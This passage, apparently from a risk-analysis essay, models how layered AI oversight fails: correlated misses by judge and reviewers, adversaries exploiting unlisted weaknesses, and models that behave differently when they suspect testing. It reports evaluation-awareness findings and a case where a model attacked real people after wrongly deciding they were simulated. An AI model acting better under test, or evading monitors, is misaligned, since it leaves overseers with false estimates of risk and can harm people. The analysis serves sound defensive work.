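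The reviewer's miss probability of 0.05 is probably too low here, because it is an average over all harmful actions and these are the ones the judge has already missed. With the φ of 0.2 assumed earlier between judge and reviewer, the reviewer would miss about 24 percent of them. An attacker who also chose actions that the reviewer was likely to miss could raise that rate further. Setting one event's probability to 1.0 doesn't update the others, so the analyst has to update them separately.

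Someone also has to decide which events to set to 1.0. If all of them are, every design fails and the calculation can't distinguish good designs from bad ones. The physical attack on 13 sites that Littlewood and Strigini describe shows that some failures are possible but hard to cause. A customer may be able to influence the text that the judge reads but not the release process, while an employee on the release team could change all three layers. The agent in the example can run commands on the company's servers, so the company needs to check whether that access extends to the shared configuration file. If it does, R2, J2 and H2 should all be set to 1.0, which leaves no protection.

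### What the worst case leaves out

Analysts can assign a probability of 1.0 only to events they have put in the tree. Jackson and colleagues doubt that analysts can list most AI failures in advance, and an opponent makes each omission more serious. Suppose an unlisted weakness lets through one harmful action in 100,000. If this happens only by accident, the weakness adds 10⁻⁵ to the total failure probability, an amount the company could reasonably ignore. Once an opponent finds the weakness and can use it at will, the opponent's probability of success is close to 1.

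Testing gives less reassurance for the same reason. The earlier calculation suggested that about 50,000 test cases with no unexplained success could support an allowance of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for unlisted causes. That holds only if the test cases resemble the actions the company will face, and an opponent has good reason to send different ones. Having skilled people try to get past the assembled stack provides more relevant evidence, but if they fail, that shows only that those people could not do it in the time they had.

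The objection is right that the raised-value search can't show that an opponent has no other route, though it can show that a few failures would leave the company with no protection. A limit that doesn't depend on recognising a harmful action, such as a database refusing large deletions from anyone, is valuable because it works against some routes that nobody has thought of.

### When one cause distorts several estimates

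The common causes discussed so far make layers fail together. A common cause can also make the estimates for several layers wrong at the same time, even if the layers have nothing in common. The most important example is a model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure comes from a single pre-release test, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

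That is strong evidence that the model often raised the possibility in that test. Considering a possibility is different from believing it, and believing it is different from acting on it. The figure also leaves open how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. A simple formula shows why these gaps matter:

Live rate − test rate = (share suspecting in tests − share suspecting live) × (harm rate without suspicion − harm rate with suspicion)

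"Rate" here means how often the agent proposes something harmful. The formula assumes the only relevant difference between tests and live use is how often the agent suspects a test. If it suspects a test equally often in both, or behaves the same whether or not it suspects one, the right-hand side is 0 and the test gives the correct rate.

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96 percent of tests and 10 percent of live tasks, and proposes something harmful once in 1,000 tasks when suspicious and once in 100 when not. All of these values except the 96 percent are invented. The rate of harmful proposals would be 0.14 percent in tests and 0.91 percent in live tasks, almost seven times as high. A company that expected 100 harmful proposals a year based on the test rate would face about 670.

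There is some evidence about whether awareness affects Mythos 5.2's behaviour, but not about how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure Anthropic takes from inside the model. By that measure, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43 percent and the 96 percent also measure different things in different tests, so the gap between them isn't the share of suspicions that had no effect.

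Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, but believing that nothing is real can also make them behave worse. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness of the test partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people who had no part in AISI's test. In replications, the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently carried out attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people.

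Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because the behaviour may be a response to the test.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company said that this could weaken behavioural tests, and that models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers think. If so, behavioural tests and monitoring, which seem to support each other, would both provide weaker evidence for related reasons. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, and plans to keep several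 parallel lines of argument.

At the example company, the judge is also a model and may judge more carefully in a test, as may reviewers who know about the test. The agent may also propose cruder harmful actions in tests, which all three layers would catch more easily. If, for these reasons, the true rates for R1, J1 and H1 were each 0.10, twice the measured values, the original total, which assumes independence, would rise from 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ to about 0.001, nearly eight times as high. If there were also 670 harmful proposals a year, the company would expect one to get through about every 17 months instead of every 74 years.

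Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Some of the company's evidence is less exposed to this problem, because the company can estimate the release failures R2, J2 and H2 from operating logs, and a fixed set of rules produces the same result for the same action in tests and in live use. For the judge and the reviewers, the company could place a few harmless test actions in the live queue and compare the results with those from its ordinary tests.

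The analyst should also check how sensitive the company's estimate is to error by varying several inputs together, rather than one at a time as analysts often do. Doubling only J1 would raise the original total to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, well within the company's own limit of 0.001, but doubling all three values that come from tests would take the total just over that limit.
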